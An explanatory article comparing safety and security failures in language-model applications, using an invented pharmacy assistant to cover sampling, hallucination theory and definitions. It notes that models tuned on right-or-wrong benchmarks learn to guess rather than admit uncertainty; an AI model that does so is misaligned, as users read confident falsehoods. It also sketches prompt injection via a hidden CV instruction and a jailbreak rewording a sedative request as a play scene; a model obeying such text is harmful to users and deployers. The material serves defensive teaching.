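# Safety risks and security risks in language-model applications: hallucination, toxic output, data extraction and jailbreaking compared

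## Parts of a language-model application and where failures arise

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in response. An application, such as a chatbot, mail summariser or coding assistant, is a product built around such a model, with its own instructions, data sources, tools and user interface. Applications carry two broad kinds of risk. A safety risk is the risk that the application harms people or property without anyone attacking it. A security risk is the risk that an adversary makes the application violate a requirement it should meet, such as keeping medical records confidential. The best-known failures are hallucination (a fluent, plausible statement that is false or lacks support in its sources), toxic output and harmful advice, data extraction (getting information that one has no right to) and jailbreaking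 (wording a request so that the model does what its rules forbid).

A hypothetical pharmacy chain puts a customer assistant on its website. The assistant uses medicine leaflets to answer questions, looks up customers' prescriptions and can send mail. The chain is the deployer, which builds and runs the application. It pays the developer, the company that trained the model, for access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, gives a similar example of deployment, in which one company's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model.

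### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is the context, meaning all the text it reads before it answers. From the context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a token comes up that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ, given the context c, is therefore a product:

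P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This formula has no term for truth, so a false continuation can have a high probability if it resembles the training text. Each chosen token then becomes part of the text that the next token depends on.

Suppose that the leaflet for a medicine allows four tablets a day, that the pharmacy assistant's answer so far reads "Take no more than", and that the model gives "four" a probability of 90%, "six" 6% and "eight" 4%. Software that draws at random from these probabilities will show a wrong number to about one customer in ten. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "four" rises to about 99.4%. At T = 0, the software always picks the most probable token.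 The answer can still be wrong, because if the model had given "six" the highest probability, every customer would read "six".

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same question. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He traced the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order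 of the additions. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower, increasing the time for a run from 26 seconds to 42 in a separate trial on a smaller model.

A pharmacist who asks the assistant a question once and gets the right dose learns that it can answer correctly, but learns less about what the next customer will read.

### What safety training changes

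Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples yields a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shifts its probabilities towards the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely and the kind they reject less likely. Some of the judging can be automated. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its Claude models criticise and revise their own answers against written principles during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant in which the developers trained a second model for safety alone, starting from the same pre-trained model, and then merged what it had learned with the abilities of their main model.

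Safety training makes some answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them. According to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, this is because pre-training gives a model abilities almost indiscriminately and later training mostly makes them usable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites earlier work that likened safety training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the published attacks taken together show that the wording of a prompt alone can reliably draw harmful abilities out of models trained not to show them.

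A developer who wants a model without the ability has to keep the model from learning it. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data, token by token, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the rest. The largest model scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Its answers to consumers' medical questions were ten times less correct than those of a model trained on the unfiltered data. These models are small by commercial standards, but the effect grew with model size over the range they tested.

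Filtering training data is of little use to a pharmacy, whose assistant needs the medical knowledge that the filtering would remove. It may not do much about abusive language either, because the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. The deployer of an ordinary assistant should assume that the model can produce nearly anything its training text contained, although training makes some of it unlikely.

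### The parts around the model

The model is one component among several. The table sets out the usual parts, with the invented pharmacy assistant as the example.

| Part | What it does | In the pharmacy assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Computes the probabilities of the next token | A developer's model, which the chain pays to use |
| System prompt | Holds the deployer's standing instructions; sits in the context, normally out of the user's sight | "Answer from the leaflets. Discuss only this customer's prescriptions." |
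| Retrieval | Looks up documents and adds them to the context | Finds passages in medicine leaflets |
| Tools | Carry out actions that the model's output requests | Prescription lookup; sending mail |
| Filters | Check text on its way in or out and block some of it | Stop insults and requests for illegal drugs |
| Logs | Record what went in, what came out and which tools ran | Kept for complaints and investigations |

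Tools let an application turn a model's text into action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the process. The context lists the available tools. The model writes a message addressed to one of them, the tool runs, and its result goes back into the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message marked as the end of its turn. The model only writes text; ordinary software looks up the prescription or sends the email. That software can check a request before acting on it, and its checks do not depend on probabilities. An application whose model can act through tools in this way is an agent. OpenAI asks for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

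How much harm a failure does depends on the whole application. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's attempts to make its own products fail, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that the same model may help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake does far more harm. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) treat safety and security as properties that arise from the interaction of models, tools and data. They add that a fault in one component can spread to others, so an investigator can learn little from the visible failure about where the fault began. Logs help to trace it, but a log of pharmacy conversations also contains medical data that can leak.

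### The parties

Five parties have a stake in the pharmacy assistant. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds and runs the application, and the user types the questions. Outsiders write text that the model reads, including manufacturers' leaflets and doctors' notes in the prescription records. The fifth party is the people whose data the application holds, most of whom are not in the conversation when something goes wrong.

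Anthropic and OpenAI make similar distinctions in their documents under different names. The deployer is an "operator" to Anthropic and a "developer" to OpenAI. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic separates those whose instructions the model should follow (Anthropic, operators and users) from those whose interests it should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. Anthropic treats documents, search results and tool results as inputs with no right to instruct the model. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. It gives tool results and quoted text "no authority".

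Any of these parties could be hostile, but a failure can occur even if none of them is. Bullwinkel and colleagues test for both cases by playing attackers as well as ordinary users who run into a fault by accident.

### One stream of instructions and data

The ranking describes how a model should behave, but no mechanism enforces it. The application labels each message it sends to the model with the message's source. The messages and labels then become a single sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it. The labels are also coarse. In OpenAI's format, the "user" label covers both what a person typed and any other data the deployer wants to supply. Plain text in a user message counts as a possible instruction unless the deployer has marked it as quoted or untrusted.

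David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine treats commands and stored data differently, and a programmer can write queries so that the engine never reads a customer's input as a command. A language model has no such separation; in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring program to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection, and it is indirect because the attacker never uses the program and only writes text that it later reads.

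Telephone companies once had the same problem. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), control signals and voices shared a line, so callers could command the exchange by whistling into the receiver, until a new standard in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Developers train models to favour instructions from the right source, and deployers mark off the data with tags. Both measures make mix-ups less likely, but David C doubts that anything will ever rule them out. A filter that removed commands from the documents would also remove most of a medicine leaflet, which consists largely of instructions such as "take with water", "do not drive" and "stop if a rash appears".

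### One request through the pharmacy assistant

A customer of the invented pharmacy logs in and writes, "How many of my new tablets can I take in a day? Please mail me the answer." The input filter passes the message. The model calls the lookup tool, which returns the customer's prescriptions, and retrieval adds a passage from the leaflet for the medicine named in them. The model writes an answer, the output filter passes it, the mail tool sends it, and the log records each step.

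A wrong dose can enter the answer at two places. Retrieval may fetch the leaflet for a different strength of the same medicine, and the model then repeats a real document accurately but the customer still takes too much. Or retrieval may fetch the right passage and the model writes the wrong number. OpenAI lists incorrect medication dosages among what it calls execution errors, where the model understands the task correctly but carries it out badly. A filter built to catch insults won't catch a wrong dose in a polite answer. The answer looks the same in both cases, so the chain needs the logged leaflet passage to tell which part failed.

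An abusive reply arises when the model generates its answer. The training text contained abuse, and although safety training has made abusive replies rare, an angry message from the customer is part of the context that affects how likely one is. After that, only the output filter can stop the reply from reaching the customer.

The lookup tool can disclose another customer's record if it accepts whatever customer number the model writes. One wrong digit then discloses a stranger's prescriptions with no attacker involved. A user may also get a neighbour's record deliberately by typing in the neighbour's number, and an outsider may do the same through text the model reads. If the tool takes the number from the login instead, it prevents all three kinds of disclosure through the tool, whatever the model writes. The mail tool needs a similar check on the address, or it may send the right record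 to the wrong person.

A jailbreak, in which a user tricks the model into giving a forbidden answer, starts with the user's message. Suppose a customer asks how to get a prescription-only sedative without a prescription, the assistant refuses, and the customer asks again, this time for a scene in a play. The new wording may not resemble the requests that the input filter blocks or that the model was trained to refuse. The login check that protects the records doesn't help, because the forbidden material comes from the model's training and not through a tool that the application could withhold.

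## How safety and security are defined and told apart

A pharmacy's lookup tool can disclose someone else's record because of a wrong digit, a nosy neighbour's query or a hidden instruction. Specialists disagree about which of these disclosures are safety failures and which are security failures. Some go by whether anyone meant to cause the failure, some by what needs protecting, and some by which property of the system the failure breaches.

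### Intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids causing "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. An attack requires an asset of some value, an adversary, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit.

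They explain the difference with a message sent over a network. Suppose a server in the invented pharmacy sends "4 tablets" to the printer that labels the boxes. Electrical noise on the line may turn the 4 into a 6. To catch such errors, the server adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. The printer repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ. An attacker can still change the 4 to a 6, compute the checksum for the new message and send both. A message authentication code is also a short number computed from the message, but it stops the attacker because computing it requires a secret key that only the server and the printer hold.

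Noise and an attacker can make the same change to a message, but only the attacker adapts to the checksum, so the engineer needs a different tool against attacks.

By this criterion, a wrong dose and an abusive reply that nobody tried to provoke are both safety failures. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that, because of limits in its training data, gives incorrect medical advice to a user who relies on it. They class jailbreaking by attackers, prompt injection and threats to confidential data as security concerns. The neighbour's lookup is therefore a security failure and the model's wrong digit is a safety failure, even though a stranger reads the same record in both cases.

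Jore (2017), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, objects that intention also plays a part in safety research and so cannot separate the two fields. A pharmacist who skips a check to shorten the queue acts intentionally but is not attacking anyone. Jore proposes to separate malicious from non-malicious acts instead, but this excludes some breaches of confidentiality from security. A woman might type in her husband's customer number, without asking him, to find out whether he can drink alcohol with his tablets. Because she means well, her lookup is not a security matter on Jore's definition, even though the pharmacy has failed to keep a medical record confidential.

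### What needs protecting

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the two by what needs protection. Safety work mostly protects the outside world from the system, and security work mostly protects the system from malicious outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their work on critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They define safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment, and security in terms of the harm the environment may do to the system. Their definition of security does not require malice, so, read literally, it covers a customer who crashes the assistant by accidentally pasting in an enormous file.

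A wrong dose and an abusive reply both harm a customer, who is part of the outside world, so both are safety failures here as well. When the neighbour gets past the access rule, the system has not been protected, which is a security failure. The person whose record he reads may then be harmed, which is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe this sequence in general terms, with a security failure leading to a safety harm, so security is often a precondition for safety. A security failure can also occur without a safety failure. A competitor who gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt has breached confidentiality, perhaps without harming any customer.

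People who agree on this criterion still classify jailbreaking differently. Qi and colleagues count the guardrail as part of the system, so they can call a jailbreak a security failure even if the answer is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby ask safety analysts to consider both harm that starts with a fault inside the system, such as a hallucination, and harm that starts outside it, for example with rogue users. If a customer tricks the assistant into explaining how to get a sedative and the sedative then injures someone, the harm runs from the system to the world, and on their account it belongs in the safety analysis.

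### The property breached

Information security has a standard list of three properties, often called the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that people cannot get information they have no right to see. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or interfered with how the system works without authority. Availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. Ghosh and colleagues add authenticity, which requires proof of who is acting, and non-repudiation, which requires records good enough that nobody can plausibly deny an action.

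The software company Red Hat classes a flaw in the AI models it supplies as a security vulnerability if someone could exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It calls unexpected behaviour an "AI safety" issue, not a vulnerability, if the behaviour affects none of the three and falls outside the model's documented purpose. The severity rating depends on the flaw and does not change if somebody later publishes a way to exploit it. An analyst using this test needs to know what a weakness would allow, but needs no evidence about anyone's motives. For example, a lookup tool that accepts any customer number is vulnerable from the day it goes live, even if data is first disclosed by accident, through a wrong digit in the number.

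The weak point of this criterion is the word "integrity", which sources define differently. A University of York information policy defines it as being accurate and complete. Under that definition, a hallucination such as an invented dose could count as a security failure even without an attacker. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, does include misinformation in its security list for language models. Qi and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires unauthorised alteration or manipulation. The wrong dose does not qualify because nobody altered the leaflet or manipulated the assistant. A jailbreak does qualify, because Qi and colleagues count it as an attack on the integrity of the guardrail. Red Hat associates safety issues with harmful content, which would make a jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer a safety issue instead.

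Availability is similarly ambiguous. Customers may be unable to reach the assistant because someone has flooded it with requests or because a disk has failed, but only the flood involves someone exploiting a weakness. The remedies also differ, since the chain could limit requests from each sender to deal with the flood and keep a spare disk to deal with the fault.

The table applies the three criteria to the invented assistant.

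| Failure in the pharmacy assistant (invented) | Intent (Lin and colleagues) | What needs protecting (Qi and colleagues) | Property breached (Red Hat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in an answer | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Abusive reply that nobody provoked | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Model writes a wrong digit and discloses a stranger's record | Safety | Safety, since no malicious outsider took part | Security, since someone could exploit the same weakness |
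| Neighbour types in another customer's number | Security | Security, then safety if the other customer suffers | Security |
| Customer jailbreaks the assistant to learn how to get a sedative | Security | Security, then safety if someone comes to harm | Safety, if the only result is a forbidden answer |

The hallucination and the unprovoked abuse each get the same classification under every criterion, and the neighbour's lookup is a security failure under all of them. The classification of the accidental disclosure and the jailbreak depends on which criterion is used.

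### Average loss and worst loss

Safety and security specialists also tend to measure risk differently. Let x be everything in the model's context and f(x) what the application does in response. L(f(x)) is the loss, a number for the harm done, which is zero if the response is harmless. The usual safety measure is an average:

average loss = E[L(f(x))], for x drawn from real use

To estimate it, a tester takes a sample of inputs as they occur in real use, works out the loss for each and averages the results. The usual security measure is a maximum:

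worst loss = max L(f(x)), over every x in A

Here A is the set of inputs that an adversary can produce, and the measure is the loss from the most damaging one. Qi and colleagues point out that developers' training methods follow the same division. In ordinary safety training, developers collect requests that the model should refuse and train it to be less likely to comply, which lowers the average loss over a fixed collection. Defence against attackers is a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to minimise a loss that the attacker tries to maximise. In adversarial training, developers search for the inputs that produce the highest loss in the current model, train on them and repeat.

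Qi and colleagues observe that a fault people would trigger by accident once in a million times may occur every time an attacker triggers it deliberately. Suppose that an odd string of characters makes the pharmacy assistant disclose another customer's record, and that one message in a million contains the string by chance. With 100,000 messages a day, the assistant discloses a record about once every ten days, an average of 0.000001 disclosures per message. Someone who discovers the string can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon and cause 1,000 disclosures, which the chain could not have predicted from last month's average.

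In this example the fault is rare because the input is rare. A fault can also be rare because the model rarely samples the wrong tokens. An attacker cannot choose those tokens directly but can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1%, this is about 63% after 100 tries.

A defence can lower the average loss without lowering the worst loss. A filter that blocks plainly worded requests for the sedative will stop most of the people who ask for it, so the average loss falls. A determined customer rewords the request and gets through, so the worst loss stays the same. According to Qi and colleagues, security researchers often lose most of their confidence in a defence once a single attack has defeated it. They also cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence for image classifiers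 still helped considerably against ordinary image corruption, even though attackers had already got past it. The chain has reason to keep the filter, as long as it doesn't rely on the filter to stop attackers.

*The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on international standards, criticises the usual safety definition of risk, a combination of probability and severity, because it holds that probability does not belong in security. The criticism is strong when the probabilities come from past incidents, because attackers change their methods. But a pharmacy with a limited budget still needs some judgement of which attacks people are likely to attempt.

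A language model can produce almost anything its training text contained, so its worst answer over all possible inputs is about as bad as an answer can be. The worst loss over all inputs is therefore of little use to a deployer. The deployer has to limit the set A with a threat model, which states who the adversary is and what that person can do. The adversary might be a customer who can type 50 messages or a supplier's employee who can edit the leaflets. The worst loss is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. If the login check on the lookup tool works as designed, the worst loss by that route is zero.

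Safety engineers also work with worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the nuclear industry defines a "design basis", the worst conditions a plant must withstand. In civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. These worst cases involve faults and conditions, not attackers. Safety work usually emphasizes average loss and security work emphasizes worst loss, but both fields use both measures.

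### The distinction in older industries

Aviation separated safety from security long before language-model applications existed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published its first security annex in 1975. The current edition, *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), covers protecting civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference". Annex 19 covers safety management. It defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident, as reproduced in ICAO's *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM*. According to Qi and colleagues, safety governance enforces technical standards and operating procedures, while security governance relies on passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police.

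The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says that nuclear safety focuses on preventing accidents and nuclear security on protecting against malicious acts, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. The agency's fuller definitions, which the Swiss university EPFL reproduces, combine this distinction with other criteria. The safety definition specifies what to protect from undue radiation hazards, namely workers, the public and the environment. The security definition covers theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer, so stealing radioactive material is a security failure even if the material never harms anyone. *Security* (2023), a page by the Norwegian oil and gas regulator Havtil, also contrasts accidents with deliberate acts.

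Definitions of safety and security agree less in their details. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared the definitions used for the power grid, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They warn that such ambiguities cause particular trouble in protecting critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to work together. They argue that clearing up the ambiguities early in a design saves time and makes it less likely that a risk goes uncovered.

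A safety framework can leave out security, as happened with American medical devices. Makers of these devices already had to follow a risk-management framework for safety. But Qi and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure the makers considered cybersecurity, and that a 2022 law made this a requirement. The omission matters because an attack on a device can injure a patient. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* also tells people who assess robots and autonomous systems to consider attacks, because an attack can create a hazard.

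Translation adds to the confusion. Spiekermann notes that German often uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both ideas, as Spanish does with *seguridad*, Portuguese with *segurança* and Swedish with *säkerhet*. Qi and colleagues give Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* as further examples. The sources conflict over Spanish, which *Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) lists with French and Italian among the languages that clearly separate the two. They may differ over whether to count single words or whole phrases. The blogger mitcdh, in *Safety Versus Security*, explains that Spanish speakers have to add an adjective or other qualifier to show which they mean. The post describes a talk on nuclear security that was written in English for the heads of nuclear facilities and translated into Spanish. At the rehearsal, someone noticed that the distinction had disappeared in the translation.

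French has two words for safety and security, but their meanings vary by industry. A glossary in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference work, defines *sûreté* as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase *sûreté nucléaire*, which means nuclear safety.

Qi and colleagues explain that in nuclear diplomacy, the United States could share safety techniques with other countries more readily than security techniques, because details of its security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Officials therefore had to specify which of the two an exchange covered, even in languages that have one word for both. Qi and colleagues expect a similar problem in international agreements on "AI safety" if one side uses the term to cover attacks and the other does not.

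### Which term includes the other

AI researchers have broadened their use of "safety" over time. According to Lin and colleagues, the AI safety concerns that became prominent from the mid-2000s were about a hypothetical future system, far more capable than people, that might harm humanity through its own flaws or goals. Human attackers were not the main concern. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and others, still concentrated on accidents and treated security as a related field. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, as quoted by Lin and colleagues, counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

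Ghosh and colleagues also make safety the umbrella term. They define it as preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as the part of safety that protects the system and its assets from adversaries. They argue that the purpose of safety is to prevent harm, and a hidden instruction that makes an agent transfer a user's money harms the user just as an error would. This definition suits someone responsible for the total harm an application does, but it weakens the distinction between safety and security. After defining both words, they say they will use them interchangeably for the rest of the document.

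Others treat AI safety as a part of AI security, as Joseph Thacker did in 2023, cited by Qi and colleagues. A broad definition of integrity, such as York's, also supports this view, because if accuracy is a security property, a wrong dose falls under security too.

According to Qi and colleagues, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security. American research funders have also separated the two. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while the defence research agency DARPA funded such work through another programme.

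Qi and colleagues want every risk assessment to cover both safety and security explicitly, though they do not insist on one set of definitions. They worry that researchers may call for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include attacks, while legislators used to the narrower sense leave attacks out. As evidence that security is neglected, they report that Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with AI security. The count is weak evidence by itself, since writers who use "safety" to cover both subjects would discuss attacks under that word.

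Accidents can also be overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the Seoul commitments, which AI companies made at an international summit in 2024, for concentrating on extreme risks from malicious users of future systems. They argue that imperfect AI will cause unemployment and a flood of mediocre information even without malicious users.

The names of public institutes have changed along with these usages. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote for a conference that the UK AI Safety Institute held in November 2024. In 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Such names are a poor guide to scope, since the British institute had already defined both terms under its old name, and Qi and colleagues found those definitions compatible with their own.

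### Whether a system needs to know intent

One objection to separating safety from security by intent is that an application cannot observe intent. The question "How many of these tablets would be dangerous?" may come from a careful patient, a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or a person who plans to poison a relative. The application receives the same text from all three, so it cannot determine whether the request is a safety or a security problem.

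The best reply is that engineers use the criterion to classify risks when they design a system, before any message arrives. The label printer has no way to detect whether noise or an attacker changed the 4 to a 6. An engineer had already decided that an attacker might reach the line, and chose an authentication code, which also catches changes caused by noise. The pharmacy chain can protect its records in the same way. Once it assumes that some users will try other people's numbers, it can tie the lookup to the login, and the tool need not judge anyone's motives.

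This reply works less well for the question about dangerous doses, because a login can't prove a good motive. The chain therefore has to treat everyone who asks the question in those words the same way. An answer that gives the warning signs of an overdose and an emergency number would help the parent and the patient, but it might also help the poisoner. Knowing that some users are hostile makes this risk easier to foresee, but doesn't settle how to weigh it against the benefit to the others.

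Intent is also hard to establish after a failure. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which ordinary users type hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into offensive behaviour. In the pharmacy, the log records which login asked for which record, but not whether the person mistyped a number, was curious about a neighbour or meant to blackmail him. An investigator can still find out which property failed, what access the person needed, and whether the same route would work for someone who meant harm.

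That is often enough for the repair, but the rest of the investigation depends more on the cause. If the neighbour acted deliberately, the chain has to check what else he opened. If the model miscopied a number, the chain has to check every other conversation where it might have done the same.

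## Hallucination

Hallucination is easy to classify as a safety risk, since an invented dose, for example, counts as a safety failure under all three criteria for telling safety from security. It is harder to define, because the model's sources can support a false statement or fail to support a true one.

### False, unsupported and out of date

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant retrieves an old leaflet that allows four tablets a day, although the manufacturer lowered the limit to three in March. If the assistant answers "six", it contradicts both the current limit and the leaflet. If it answers "four", it matches the leaflet but gives an outdated dose. If it answers "three", perhaps because its training text included the new limit, the customer gets the right dose but the answer contradicts the leaflet cited for it.

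Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into two categories in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the user's prompt. For example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three instead of one. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world. The same model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when they asked for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.

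*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer from legal software as hallucinated if it is false or cites a source that does not support it. By this definition, the pharmacy assistant's correct answer, "three", is a hallucination when the assistant cites the old leaflet. In contrast, Kalai and Vempala's mathematical theory (2024) defines a fact as any statement in the body of text from which the training examples come, according to *Innovation* (2026). A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, so an outdated limit counts as a fact as long as the text still contains it.

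How hallucination is defined affects the remedy. Software that compares answers with the leaflet will correctly flag "six". It will accept "four" because the error is in the leaflet itself, which only a new leaflet can correct. It will also flag "three", the only safe answer.

### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make false statements even if every training example were true. Their proof relates producing valid statements to recognising them.

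Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and q(x) the probability that the model produces statement x. The model's error rate is the sum of q(x) over all of E. Now imagine a classification test in which half the examples come from the training text and half are false statements picked at random from E. The model can serve as a classifier if we count it as accepting x when q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and as rejecting x otherwise. The result is:

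error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false statement, which happens only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and all of that probability is part of the model's error rate. It can also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. Since the probabilities add up to one, most of the probability missing from true statements goes to false ones. The factor of two appears because each half of the test contributes only half of the misclassification rate.

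The two subtracted terms are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the training text that the model accepts and the share of its own output. If the model misclassifies 10% of the examples and δ is 1%, it gets at least about 18% of the birthdays wrong.

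Pre-training lowers the average of −log q(x) over the training text, which tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the average further. Training that works well leaves few such improvements to make.

This bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Their bound applies to base models and depends on calibration, which post-training can change. In the OpenAI measurements they reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

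### Facts that appear once in training

The theory also predicts which facts a model will get wrong. It uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a pharmacist goes through 100 prescriptions and finds 20 for medicines that occur only once in the pile. The next prescription then has an estimated 20% chance of being for a medicine not in the pile.

If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. Many of those questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set. The model cannot infer these dates, but it has learned from the text that people usually answer such questions with a date.

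The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. If s is the share of the N training examples that concern a fact seen only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, it falls below 8%, because the third term alone is nearly 12 percentage points. "At least 20%" is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

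The theorem assumes arbitrary facts, with no pattern that would let a model work out one from the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but doses fit it less well because related medicines often have similar limits. Kalai and colleagues also observe that large models seldom err on facts that the training text mentions often, such as Einstein's birthday. The pharmacy assistant is therefore more likely to invent an interaction between two rare medicines than the daily limit for a common painkiller.

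Language models also make counting and arithmetic errors that aren't caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Similarly, if the pharmacy assistant made mistakes converting milligrams to tablets, giving it a calculator would help more than giving it more leaflets.

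### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because developers tune their models to do well on tests that penalize the admission. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. "I don't know" can earn some credit there, but possibly less than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

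When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than declining to answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on average than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, even though the guessing model's users read more false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a guess that has probability c of being right, the expected score is:

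c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess made with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary marking, the same guess averages 0.6. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the guess averages 0.2, so the model should answer.

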